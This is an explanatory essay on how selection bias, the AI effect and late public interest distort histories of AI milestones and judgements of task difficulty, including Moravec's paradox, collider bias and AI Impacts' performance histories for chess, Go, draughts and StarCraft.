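# Selection bias in the history of AI milestones and in judgements of which tasks are hard to automate

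## What selection bias is and how it enters the history of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that require intelligence when people do them. Popular histories of the field follow a short list of events. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. In 2026 AI settled several famous open problems in research mathematics. Some versions are shorter. *This Could Be Important* (2019), Pamela McCorduck's memoir of nearly sixty years among AI researchers, describes machines that came to beat any human at checkers, then chess,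 then the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, then Go.

Machines have also taken over much work that seldom appears on such lists. Automatic exchanges connect the telephone calls that operators used to connect by hand. Sorting machines read the addresses on envelopes. Software plans routes for drivers and delivery firms and flags suspicious payments for banks. Few histories mention this kind of work, though a 2001 article in American Heritage did include fraud detection and reading machines for the blind in a sentence on everyday applications that people "sometimes" call artificial intelligence.

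People usually rely on famous events in the history of AI to judge how fast machines are improving or which work they will take over next. How reliable these judgements are depends on how those events became famous.

### Samples, populations and a waiting room

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as routing a call or proving a theorem. A task is automated when a machine does it without human help, to the standard of the people who did it before. Some definitions are stricter. The 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys on Progress in AI asked researchers when unaided machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts, a research group that documents those surveys, adds that a few diners' preference for human waiters should not count against the machine. The cost condition matters more, because a machine can do a task in a laboratory decades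 before it can do it commercially for less than a worker is paid.

A milestone is a publicly noted first, such as a machine beating a champion or solving a famous problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. In statistics, the population is the full set of cases that a question is about, and the sample is the set of cases that someone looks at. For the question "how hard is human work to automate?", the population is all the tasks that people do or used to do, and the milestones are a tiny sample of it.

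Selection bias is the error that arises when someone picks cases in a way related to what they are measuring. Even a small sample can be free of it. Suppose ten patients arrive at a walk-in clinic each hour. Nine of them wait five minutes and one waits an hour, so the average wait is ten and a half minutes. A visitor drops in at random moments and asks everyone in the waiting room how long their total wait will be. The answers average about 36 minutes, because the room nearly always holds a patient with an hour-long wait, while patients with short waits are there only briefly. This average is wrong even though every patient answered truthfully, and a hundred more visits would make the visitor more confident in it without correcting it.

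The size of the error follows a simple rule. Let *Y* be the quantity of interest (the wait) and *p* the chance that a given case gets into the sample. Then

$$E[Y \mid \text{picked}] = E[Y] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p)}{E[p]}$$

The left side is the average the observer sees, and *E*[*Y*] is the true average. The covariance, Cov(*Y*, *p*), is positive when large values of *Y* are more likely to be included, negative when small values are, and zero when selection is unrelated to *Y*. In the clinic, the chance of meeting a patient is proportional to that patient's wait, and the extra term is about 26 minutes. For AI milestones, *Y* might be the difficulty of a task or the number of years machines needed to master it. Nobody drew the milestones at random, so the extra term is unlikely to be zero. Its sign and size depend on how tasks got onto the list.

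### Where selection enters

Selection enters the history of AI when researchers choose tasks, when outsiders begin to watch, when someone announces a result, and when people later decide whether a success still counts as AI.

AI researchers have never chosen their tasks by surveying human work. The best-known task, conversation, came out of a dispute over what makes people special. Until 1949 the British mathematician Alan Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) attributes the change of test to critics, among them Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, who demanded mastery of language instead of chess, which they found unimpressive because it runs on fixed rules. Turing's 1950 paper then made conversation the test.

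Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observed that commercial robots, whose designers drew on twenty years of AI research, had become too practical to interest many AI specialists. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* says that both the easiest and the hardest tasks get little attention. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are trivial for people and machines alike, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and nobody remarks on it. Tasks that defeat both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, attract little serious work because they show so little progress. Researchers talk mostly about the remaining tasks and generalise from them. The best-known of these generalisations is Moravec's paradox, the claim that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines and the reverse. Benchmarks narrow the selection further. According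 to Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, the field has mainly measured its technical progress on public challenge datasets, and researchers abandon easier datasets for harder ones, which makes progress difficult to follow over long periods.

Outsiders tend to notice progress late. The self-driving car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago, but AI as Normal Technology argues that the public and policymakers are reacting only now, when self-driving cars and trucks are already in traffic. Anyone who started paying attention at this point would date the whole change to the last few years.

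Mathematics raises the same problem of dating. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) notes that an older table of AI tasks includes none of the abilities that seemed salient in 2025, such as programming, image generation and mathematics. It treats them as new abilities that came with larger models and better algorithms. This fairly describes when machines became competent, but it is misleading about how long researchers had been trying, since McCorduck recalls that by 1965 proving theorems was already one of the standard things they tried to make computers do. Machines took about sixty years to become good at mathematics if we count from the early attempts, but only a few if we count from when most people noticed.

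Selective announcements skew the record further. American Heritage reports that many industrial AI applications appeared in the 1980s and most of them failed, and that in 1989 the Pentagon gave up on a "smart truck" meant to drive itself across a battlefield. Timelines of AI rarely include cancelled projects like this one. A reader who sees only the successes cannot work out a success rate, because the number of attempts is missing.

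Selection bias also affects which individual outputs people see. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that attention goes to whatever most exceeds expectations. Public debate therefore draws on AI systems' best outputs and neglects their typical ones. Typical outputs get better as the systems improve, but the outputs people share are still among the best.

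Any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" can be met by a fluke if X is vague, and the record then includes events that do not belong in it. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of Racter, a simple special-purpose program credited with writing a book. Racter had none of the intellectual strengths that writing a book normally takes, and people found the book interesting only because a computer had written it. The essay also notes that programs were "passing" the Turing test as early as the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified.

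### The AI effect

The last point of selection comes after a machine succeeds at a task. Gonçalves describes the AI effect, in which people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds.

The usual slogan for this, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", misquotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a web page of professional adages and coinages, Tesler gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dates the remark to about 1970. He adds that others named it the AI effect. The earliest book on his list of citations is Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), so the 1970 date rests on his memory.

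The popular version is about the label "AI" and which projects it covers. Tesler's own wording is about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore call whatever a machine or an animal can do something other than intelligence.

Turing noticed something similar in 1948. In a report that Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that when we can explain and predict an object's behaviour "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One observer might then see intelligence in a machine where another, who had worked out its rules, would not. Understanding how the machine works is enough to explain this difference, without assuming that the second observer's pride was wounded.

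*Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, describes an "AI effect" or "odd paradox" in which AI brings a new technology into common use, people grow accustomed to it and stop considering it AI, and something newer takes its place. It cites McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, first published in 1979. In a short piece for the website Edge, McCorduck wrote that the central issue is the social definition of "thinking", as opposed to a scientific one.

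A* search finds the shortest path through a network, and games use it to move characters around a map. Packt's *Always one step ahead* notes that it was a novel AI technique in the 1960s and is now a commonplace algorithm. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly notes that many people once considered turning speech into text to be AI, while many users of smartphones and smart speakers now regard it as simply a tool.

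Some of this reclassification may be justified. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the AI effect as what often happens when a system solves a task "without full-fledged intelligence", and lists supply chain planning among the jobs that specialised systems perform more predictably than people. On that view, people have learned that a task they thought needed general intelligence did not. It can therefore be right to remove the task from a history of intelligence, but removing it from a history of automation is always a mistake, because the machine does the work whatever people call it.

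To see how much the habit could distort the record, suppose machines master 16 new tasks in every decade for five decades, and that in each later decade half of the successes still called AI lose the name. A list drawn up at the end would hold 16 tasks from the latest decade, then 8, 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier ones. It would include only 31 of the 80 successes, more than half of them from the last ten years, and would make steady progress look as if it had doubled every decade. The rate of loss here is invented, because the evidence for the AI effect consists of examples and recollections, which do not give a rate.

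Successes do not all fade in the same way. According to American Heritage, most people soon saw Deep Blue's victory as a demonstration that chess comes down to a mass of complex calculations. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* likewise describes chess as suddenly mattering less in discussions of intelligence after 1997. Yet the match is still on nearly every list of AI milestones, including the one in that article. Quiet, useful successes such as A* search, which lack the date, loser and photographs of a public contest, seem to be the ones that disappear altogether.

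Automatic telephone exchanges were in service decades before researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s, so they did not have that label to lose. Histories of AI omit them because of where historians draw the boundary of the subject. Mishra and colleagues report that the definition of AI affects estimates of research productivity, investment and effects on the labour market. They also report that Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd, a participant in their workshop, warned against filtering out closely related work that falls outside the chosen definition.

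### What "difficult" can mean

Arguments about which tasks machines will master next turn on the word "difficult", which has at least three meanings.

One way to measure how hard a task is for people is to time them, as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does. Its original method averaged the times of only the people who succeeded, which introduces a selection bias. If nine experts out of ten give up and the tenth finishes in an hour, the method records the task as taking an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adjusts the estimate for the success rate, where data on it exist.

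A task can also be difficult in the sense that it has stayed unsolved for many years, but that is a poor guide to whether it is difficult in any other sense. Computers did badly at recognising objects in photographs for decades, until their performance improved sharply around 2012. AI as Normal Technology points out that the main scientific ideas behind that improvement already existed in the 1980s. It attributes the delay to hardware, since researchers had only just begun to run AI on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. Other problems stay open for a long time because hardly anyone works on them.

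Finally, a task can take a lot of computation, data or engineers' time to automate. In route planning, the amount depends heavily on the exact wording of the task. A phone can find the shortest way between two addresses. But finding the best round trip through several hundred stops belongs to a family of problems for which computer scientists know no method that is both exact and fast in every case, and they have strong reasons to doubt that one exists. Delivery firms make do with routes that are close to the best.

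A task that is hard in one of these three senses is often easy in another. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is laborious for a person, but it was never a long-standing problem for electronic computers and takes them very little computation. Recognising a cat takes a child no effort, but computer scientists needed decades to get computers to do it. A survey of which jobs people find demanding measures human difficulty, and a count of the years a problem stood open measures its age, but writers on AI progress regularly use both as if they measured how much computation a task takes.

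## Theory: how the choice of tasks and the timing of interest distort apparent difficulty

The best-known view in AI is that the tasks people find hard are easy for machines, and vice versa. If that is right, we can forecast automation by asking workers what they struggle with and predicting that those tasks will be automated first. We would predict the opposite order if the same tasks were hard for both people and machines, and workers' answers would not help if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated.

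### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to bring computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He was comparing two groups of tasks on the computers of his day. People have since turned this comparison into a much broader rule, Moravec's paradox, which covers every task and which they also apply to future machines.

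Moravec's later paper *The Universal Robot* describes the experience behind his claim. By 1965 computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By the time of the paper, Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could still build only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

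People agree on these facts but dispute whether they generalise. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued, in his essay for AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had ever tested the rule. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. But someone has to choose the sample, and AI researchers tend to pass over tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. They like tasks such as playing soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, because people have shown that these tasks are possible, which makes them good tests of progress. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines, and companies spend heavily on making it faster and cheaper because it is useful. Anyone who looks only at tasks like soccer and web search will see a strong negative correlation between the two ratings, whatever the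 full set of tasks looks like.

An earlier post on an internet forum made a similar argument, attributing the paradox to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Single-digit arithmetic is easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting is hard for both, but neither fact is surprising, so people don't think of them as evidence. The post concluded that how hard a task is for people is barely related to how hard it is for computers. It explains the pattern by which examples people remember, whereas Narayanan explains it by which topics researchers choose, and either effect could produce the pattern by itself.

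### A model of which tasks people notice

Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Suppose also that people notice 5% of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, and 60% of the rest.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, 5 noticed | 100 tasks, 60 noticed |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, 60 noticed | 100 tasks, 5 noticed |

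Statisticians measure correlation in a table like this with a number called phi, which runs from −1 to 1. Write *a* and *d* for the counts in the two matching cells (easy for both, hard for both) and *b* and *c* for the counts in the two mixed cells. Then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Across all 400 tasks, phi is zero. Across the 130 that people notice, it is (5 × 5 − 60 × 60) / (65 × 65), or about −0.85. Of the 65 noticed tasks that are hard for people, 60 are easy for machines. An observer who trusted this sample would estimate that 92% of the tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, when the true share is 50%.

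This is an example of collider bias, a false correlation between two properties that comes from looking only at cases selected on the basis of both. The name comes from diagrams that draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines both affect whether a task gets noticed, so their arrows collide at "noticed".

Only some kinds of selection have this effect. If people noticed 60% of the tasks that are hard for people and 5% of the easy ones, regardless of how machines did, phi would stay at zero. It would also stay at zero if being hard for people tripled a task's chance of being noticed and being easy for machines doubled it, because two unrelated properties stay uncorrelated when their effects on that chance multiply. The argument therefore depends on the more specific premise that the mismatch itself attracts attention. Narayanan's account of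 soccer and web search and the forum post's account of memory both give reasons to believe this, but neither includes a measurement of the effect.

The rates of 5% and 60% are invented. With rates of 20% and 40%, phi would be only −0.33. A strong filter can make a real positive correlation look negative. If each matching cell contains 150 tasks and each mixed cell contains 50, the true phi is 0.5, but at the original rates the observed phi is −0.6. At those rates, in a symmetrical table of this kind, the true phi would have to be above 0.85 for the noticed tasks to show a positive correlation.

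If the true phi were −0.5, the same filtering would make it look like −0.95, which is hard to tell from −0.85 or even −0.6 in a list of anecdotes. A collection of striking examples would look much the same whether or not Moravec's rule were true, so the model shows that selection could have created the paradox but can't show that it did.

### The defence from evolution and computation

Moravec also had an evolutionary argument for expecting the pattern, which doesn't depend on which examples people remember. In *The Universal Robot* he argued that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Rational thought of the kind used in chess is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and in absolute terms people are not very good at it. They overlook their enormous skill at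 seeing because everyone else has it too.

Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, applied the same idea to office work. A clerk finds sums tiring mostly because the brain must ignore so much else to do them, such as the feel of the chair or the noise down the hall, while the sums themselves use very little of the brain. He judged reasoning programs to be as shallow as the robot vision programs of the time, and thought they looked better because they were being compared with people at something people do awkwardly.

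Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, tried to put numbers on this by starting from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. He wrote that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take around 100 trillion instructions a second. *The Universal Robot* had put the figure at ten trillion. The last step assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, which nobody knew.

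Arithmetic is at the other extreme. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand. He published the result in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 engineers testing a new computer used it to calculate more than a billion digits. Moravec concluded that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

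Unlike the popular rule, this version of the paradox should hold only until computers become powerful enough. Moravec thought that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate computers would make up a millionfold deficit in forty. By at least one estimate, they have now done so in raw power. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, puts the brain at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, similar to a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A shortage of computing power is therefore no longer a good explanation for clumsy robots.

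Erdil instead argues that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks. He reasons that an AI system's performance depends on its computation, data and algorithms. Leading systems already match or exceed the brain on computation and get far more data, so where people still do better, the algorithms must be responsible. Evolution can't have written the brain's knowledge directly into the genes, because the brain's 100 trillion connections would hold something like 100 terabytes and the human genome only a few hundred megabytes. But it could tune the brain's layout and way of learning, and would have done so most thoroughly for skills that are both very old and very valuable for reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but Erdil argues that an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it.

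He also suggests why these skills look easy. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the median person, and heavy natural selection on a skill leaves little variation in it. Nearly everyone sees and walks well, so we think seeing and walking are easy, while some mathematicians are many times more productive than others, so we think mathematics is hard. This implies that, among tasks for which people have trained equally long, the ones with the widest gap between the median and the best should be automated first.

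One reader objected in the comments that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another replied that running is an ancient skill and gymnastics is not. Walking a marathon takes about nine hours, 4.5 times the record of about two, whereas 4.5 times as much thinking time would not let a random person beat a top chess player. The reply is reasonable, but it exposes a problem with the prediction, because variation in running and variation in chess have no common unit.

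Erdil opens his essay by saying that the two difficulties correlate weakly at best, so he is not really defending the popular rule. But he also rejects the idea that they are unrelated. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so he would expect a positive correlation, and he thinks the priorities of natural selection have obscured it.

Narayanan finds the evolutionary story dubious. Reasoning may be new, he replies, but it builds on what animal brains learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without that foundation. Reasoning was also never easy for AI in general. Moravec had praised STRIPS, a planning system from around 1970 that could work out how to stack blocks, but systems of this kind did well only in closed domains with a complete set of rules, such as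 chess, and broke down in real-world settings. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines.

This objection is a good one against the slogan but weaker against Moravec, who had made much the same complaint. He wrote that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he counted common sense, like perception, among the abilities that are hard for machines.

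Narayanan's other example is computer vision, which people cited in support of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. If people drop examples that stop fitting, the remaining examples will always fit. But Narayanan explains the timing by the late arrival of graphics processors in AI research, which fits fairly well with Moravec's belief that vision needed more computation. The episode counts against using the paradox to predict that a skill will stay hard, but slightly supports Moravec's account of why it was hard to begin with.

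The "hard for both" group is also unstable, since until recently it included some open mathematical problems that AI has since solved. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, write that recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems put the latest systems on a level with highly skilled human researchers. It is debatable whether a problem is "easy" for AI if the proof takes a great deal of computation, but such a problem clearly no longer belongs among the tasks that neither humans nor AI can do. Narayanan's description of the group as neglected also fits hit songs and stock prices better than mathematics, because mathematicians do serious work on many open problems.

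He suggests that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer quickly and accurately. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn who won each one, but it can't get reliable judgements of millions of legal arguments. The progress in mathematics fits this suggestion, since software can check a formal proof. It doesn't fit a general claim that reasoning is either easy or hard for machines.

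### What happens when researchers measure both difficulties

Several recent studies have measured difficulty for people and for AI models on the same material. None comes close to covering all tasks, but they show how much apparent difficulty depends on which tasks are chosen.

Wang and colleagues gave people and three leading models 100 puzzles of five types, including arithmetic puzzles (combine four numbers to make 24), mazes and sudoku. They measured difficulty by the time people took to reach a correct answer and by the amount of text the models generated while reasoning. Within each type, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to be those on which the models generated more text, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every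 model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

Both results are correct. An awkward set of four numbers is harder for people and machines alike, but arithmetic as a whole suits machines better than mazes do. A researcher who studied only mazes would have reported that human difficulty predicts machine difficulty, while one who mixed mazes with arithmetic would have rediscovered Moravec's paradox. Both people and models could solve all these puzzles reliably, so the whole study falls in the "easy for both" cell of the table.

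Comparisons within a single field usually find a weak or moderate positive relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on text tasks, reports a rank correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on items that more of the human judges got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected those items but found no single cause.

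Other studies find almost no relationship between human and model difficulty, though their measures of human difficulty are indirect. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question in six datasets was for models. It compared these estimates with school grade, question length, the number of reasoning steps and similar measures, and found little or no positive correlation on most of the datasets. Answer length correlated with model difficulty at 0.56 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.28 in a broader exam. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pooled studies of AI systems that mark short written answers, found that agreement between human markers did not predict how well models would do on an item. But markers may disagree because a question is ambiguous,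 and a long question is not always a hard one. Noisy measures like these pull correlations towards zero, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear that human and model difficulty are unrelated.

The exceptions are often in the areas that Moravec named. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that process both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six kinds of test. The tests that were harder for children were generally harder for the models too, and this pattern was stronger for the better models. But every model did about as well as guessing on mental rotation, which involves picking which of two shapes is a rotated version of a third. With only six kinds of test, dropping one or two could change the correlation a lot.

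*CogToM* (2026), a test of whether language models can reason about other people's minds, found that most tasks were similarly difficult for people and models. But on its perception tasks, human experts agreed on every answer, while average model accuracy was below 30%. The study presents this as Moravec's paradox. Because the test is for language models, the cause is probably not the difficulty of processing raw images, which Moravec had in mind.

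*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents. Of those that would take under half an hour, 44.4% were hard and only 11.1% were easy. One reason was that people can easily close a moving pop-up window, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

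Long tasks were hard for agents more often than short ones, so the relationship here is positive. The scarcity of tasks that were easy for both humans and agents is harder to interpret, because the designers wanted to challenge agents after leading ones had reached about 80% on the previous version. A test built for that purpose will contain few easy tasks of any length.

### What a fair test would sample

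A fair test would begin with a list of tasks compiled without AI in mind. The closest thing to one is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with about 19,000 statements of what workers in more than 900 occupations do. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used it to estimate which jobs are most open to automation. He had three AI models rate each task on four features. One was how much people's performance varies, which Erdil treats as a sign that evolution has not perfected the skill. Management, science and engineering were rated the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least.

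Schaal describes the results as consistent with Moravec's paradox. They could hardly have been otherwise, because the ratings are based on the assumption that the paradox holds. A test of the paradox would need to replace those ratings with observations of how people and machines perform.

Even a complete list of jobs would include few problems that defeat everyone, because employers pay for little work that no person can do. If the model's "hard for both" cell were empty and people noticed every task in the other three, phi would be −0.5, although it was zero for the original 400 tasks. Some paid work, such as surgery, is hard for both, so the real distortion would be smaller. Job lists also omit most unpaid activities, such as recognising friends. A fair test would also need everyday activities and unsolved problems, taken from lists settled before anyone knew the results.

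Measuring the correlation across all tasks would also require a rule for counting them. Recognising a cat and recognising a dog could be one task or two, and a researcher could move the correlation in either direction by splitting some activities more finely than others. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would solve this for paid work, but unsolved problems have no equally natural weight. The correlation may therefore not have a single value. The results from Wang and colleagues suggest reporting two figures for any list, one within each kind of task and one between kinds, and dating them because machines change.

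### Late interest

The model so far has covered which tasks people notice, but it also matters when they notice them. Late interest, where people start paying attention to a task only after machines have become fairly good at it, makes progress look faster than it was.

Suppose machines start at 0 points on two tasks and master each at 100. On task X they gain 1 point a year, and nobody takes an interest until they reach 90. On task Y they gain 4 points a year, and people follow the work from the start.

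| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year | 1 | 4 |
| Score when people notice | 90 | 0 |
| Years from notice to mastery | 10 | 25 |
| Years from first attempt to mastery | 100 | 25 |

A task's visible duration is the time from when it attracts interest to when a machine masters it. By that measure, X looks two and a half times as easy as Y, although machines took four times as long to master it. An observer who assumes that work on X began when people noticed it will think machines improved by 100 points in ten years, which is ten times the true speed.

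If machines gain *g* points a year and people notice at a score of *n*, then

$$\text{visible duration} = \frac{100-n}{g}, \qquad \text{true duration} = \frac{100}{g}$$

If people noticed every task at 90, each visible duration would be a tenth of the true one. Progress would look ten times as fast as it really was, but the ranking of tasks by difficulty would still be right. The ranking goes wrong only when people notice different tasks at different stages. If they follow Y from the start, X looks easier whenever they first notice it above 75.

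The stages differ for ordinary reasons. Researchers and reporters follow a contest such as chess for decades because the games are public and weak programs are fun to beat. A program that can do most of a routine office job but still makes too many mistakes to be useful interests only the people working on it. Scoring also affects when people notice progress. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available marks with credit for partial success. Someone who counts only finished work will notice the progress later than someone who counts partial success, and will think it happened faster.

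Late interest also hides the slowest tasks. If machines gained half a point a year on a task Z, they would need 180 years to reach 90, and nobody would list Z until then. An average over the tasks people have noticed therefore leaves out Z and other tasks with similarly slow progress.

Real progress is seldom linear. If machines improve slowly at first and then quickly, the last ten points take less than a tenth of the time, and visible durations shrink even further. If the last few points are the hardest, the distortion is smaller. Telling these cases apart requires performance records that start before a task became popular.

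### Neglect that looks like difficulty

Counting the time to a solution from too early a date causes the opposite error. Suppose someone poses a mathematical problem, nobody works on it for 60 years, and then a graduate student solves it in a week. Its age wrongly suggests that it was extremely hard.

How long a problem stays open depends on how often people try it and how likely each attempt is to succeed. If there are *r* serious attempts a year and each has a chance *s* of success, then, treating attempts as independent,

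$$\text{expected years open} = \frac{1}{r \times s}$$

A problem that gets one serious attempt every 30 years, with an even chance of success each time, will stay open for 60 years on average. A problem that gets 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, will stay open for about five. The neglected problem stays open 12 times as long, even though each attempt on it is 50 times more likely to succeed. Judging difficulty by how long a problem stays open would therefore rank these two in the wrong order.

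This matters for judging AI because machines can try very many problems with little effort. The first ones they solve will tend to be those with a high chance of success per attempt. Among problems that have been open for decades, these are mostly the ones few people had tried, such as the more obscure questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A headline such as "AI solves a 60-year-old problem" is then true but sounds more impressive than it should.

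A problem's age is evidence of difficulty when we know that people have been trying to solve it. If 300 serious and independent attempts have failed, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%. We can't estimate that chance from the fact that a problem has been open for 60 years if nobody has tried it. Real attempts are less informative than in this example, since mathematicians often try the same ideas as their predecessors, and a new technique can suddenly raise the chance of success. Even so, a rough count of failures is a better guide to difficulty than the problem's age.

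The same doubt applies to some of Narayanan's examples of tasks that are hard for both people and machines. He is careful to say that they are hard for AI "as far as anyone knows". He points to the lack of progress, but we should also expect little progress on a problem that few people work on. An undeciphered script may be beyond any machine because too little of the writing survives, or it may have had only a handful of serious attempts.

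## Long performance records in games and image recognition

In 2020 AI Impacts published a series of performance histories that can show how much late interest distorts the apparent speed of progress. For each task, its researchers chose a performance scale and looked for the earliest machine attempt. They marked when machines passed a human beginner and when machines matched or passed the best people whose results the researchers could find.

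| Task | First attempt | Beginner level | Expert or champion level | Years from beginner to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts (checkers) | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 1998 or earlier | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

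Machines took decades to cross the human range in each of the games, but only three years in image recognition. Some of the dates behind these figures are much more certain than others.

### Where the dates come from

Chess has the best scale. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference *d* between two ratings predicts the share of the points that the stronger player will win:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

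A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available game points. Beginners have ratings of around 800 and professionals around 2200, and Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when the Bernstein program, the first to play complete games, was rated about 800. That rating comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source. The end date has better support. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which is based on games between programs, while the best human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851.

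A companion page, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, instead dates superhuman chess to Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The 2020 history rejects that date because winning one match does not prove a program has the higher rating.

The early Go dates are guesses, because programs seldom entered human tournaments in those years and so had no tournament ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, starts with a program that Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968 and infers that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The early ratings come from Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, where one of the headings on Go is "Educated Guesswork".

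Grace's end date is May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Their three games are too few to show which was stronger, but in October DeepMind revealed a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes its history mostly from Wikipedia, where the researchers found several discrepancies. It says that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a draughts program on television in 1956. Its evidence that the program played at least as well as a beginner includes a report that IBM's share price rose 15 points when shareholders saw the program. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer.

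StarCraft is a war game in which both sides move at once and neither can see the whole map. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) dates beginner-level play to the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs told him privately that a program could probably have beaten a new player then. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, but at the sequel, StarCraft II, so the record joins two different games. Performance in the years between is hard to trace. Kim (2018) points out that the annual competitions ranked programs by their results against each other, which may do little to produce programs that can compete with people.

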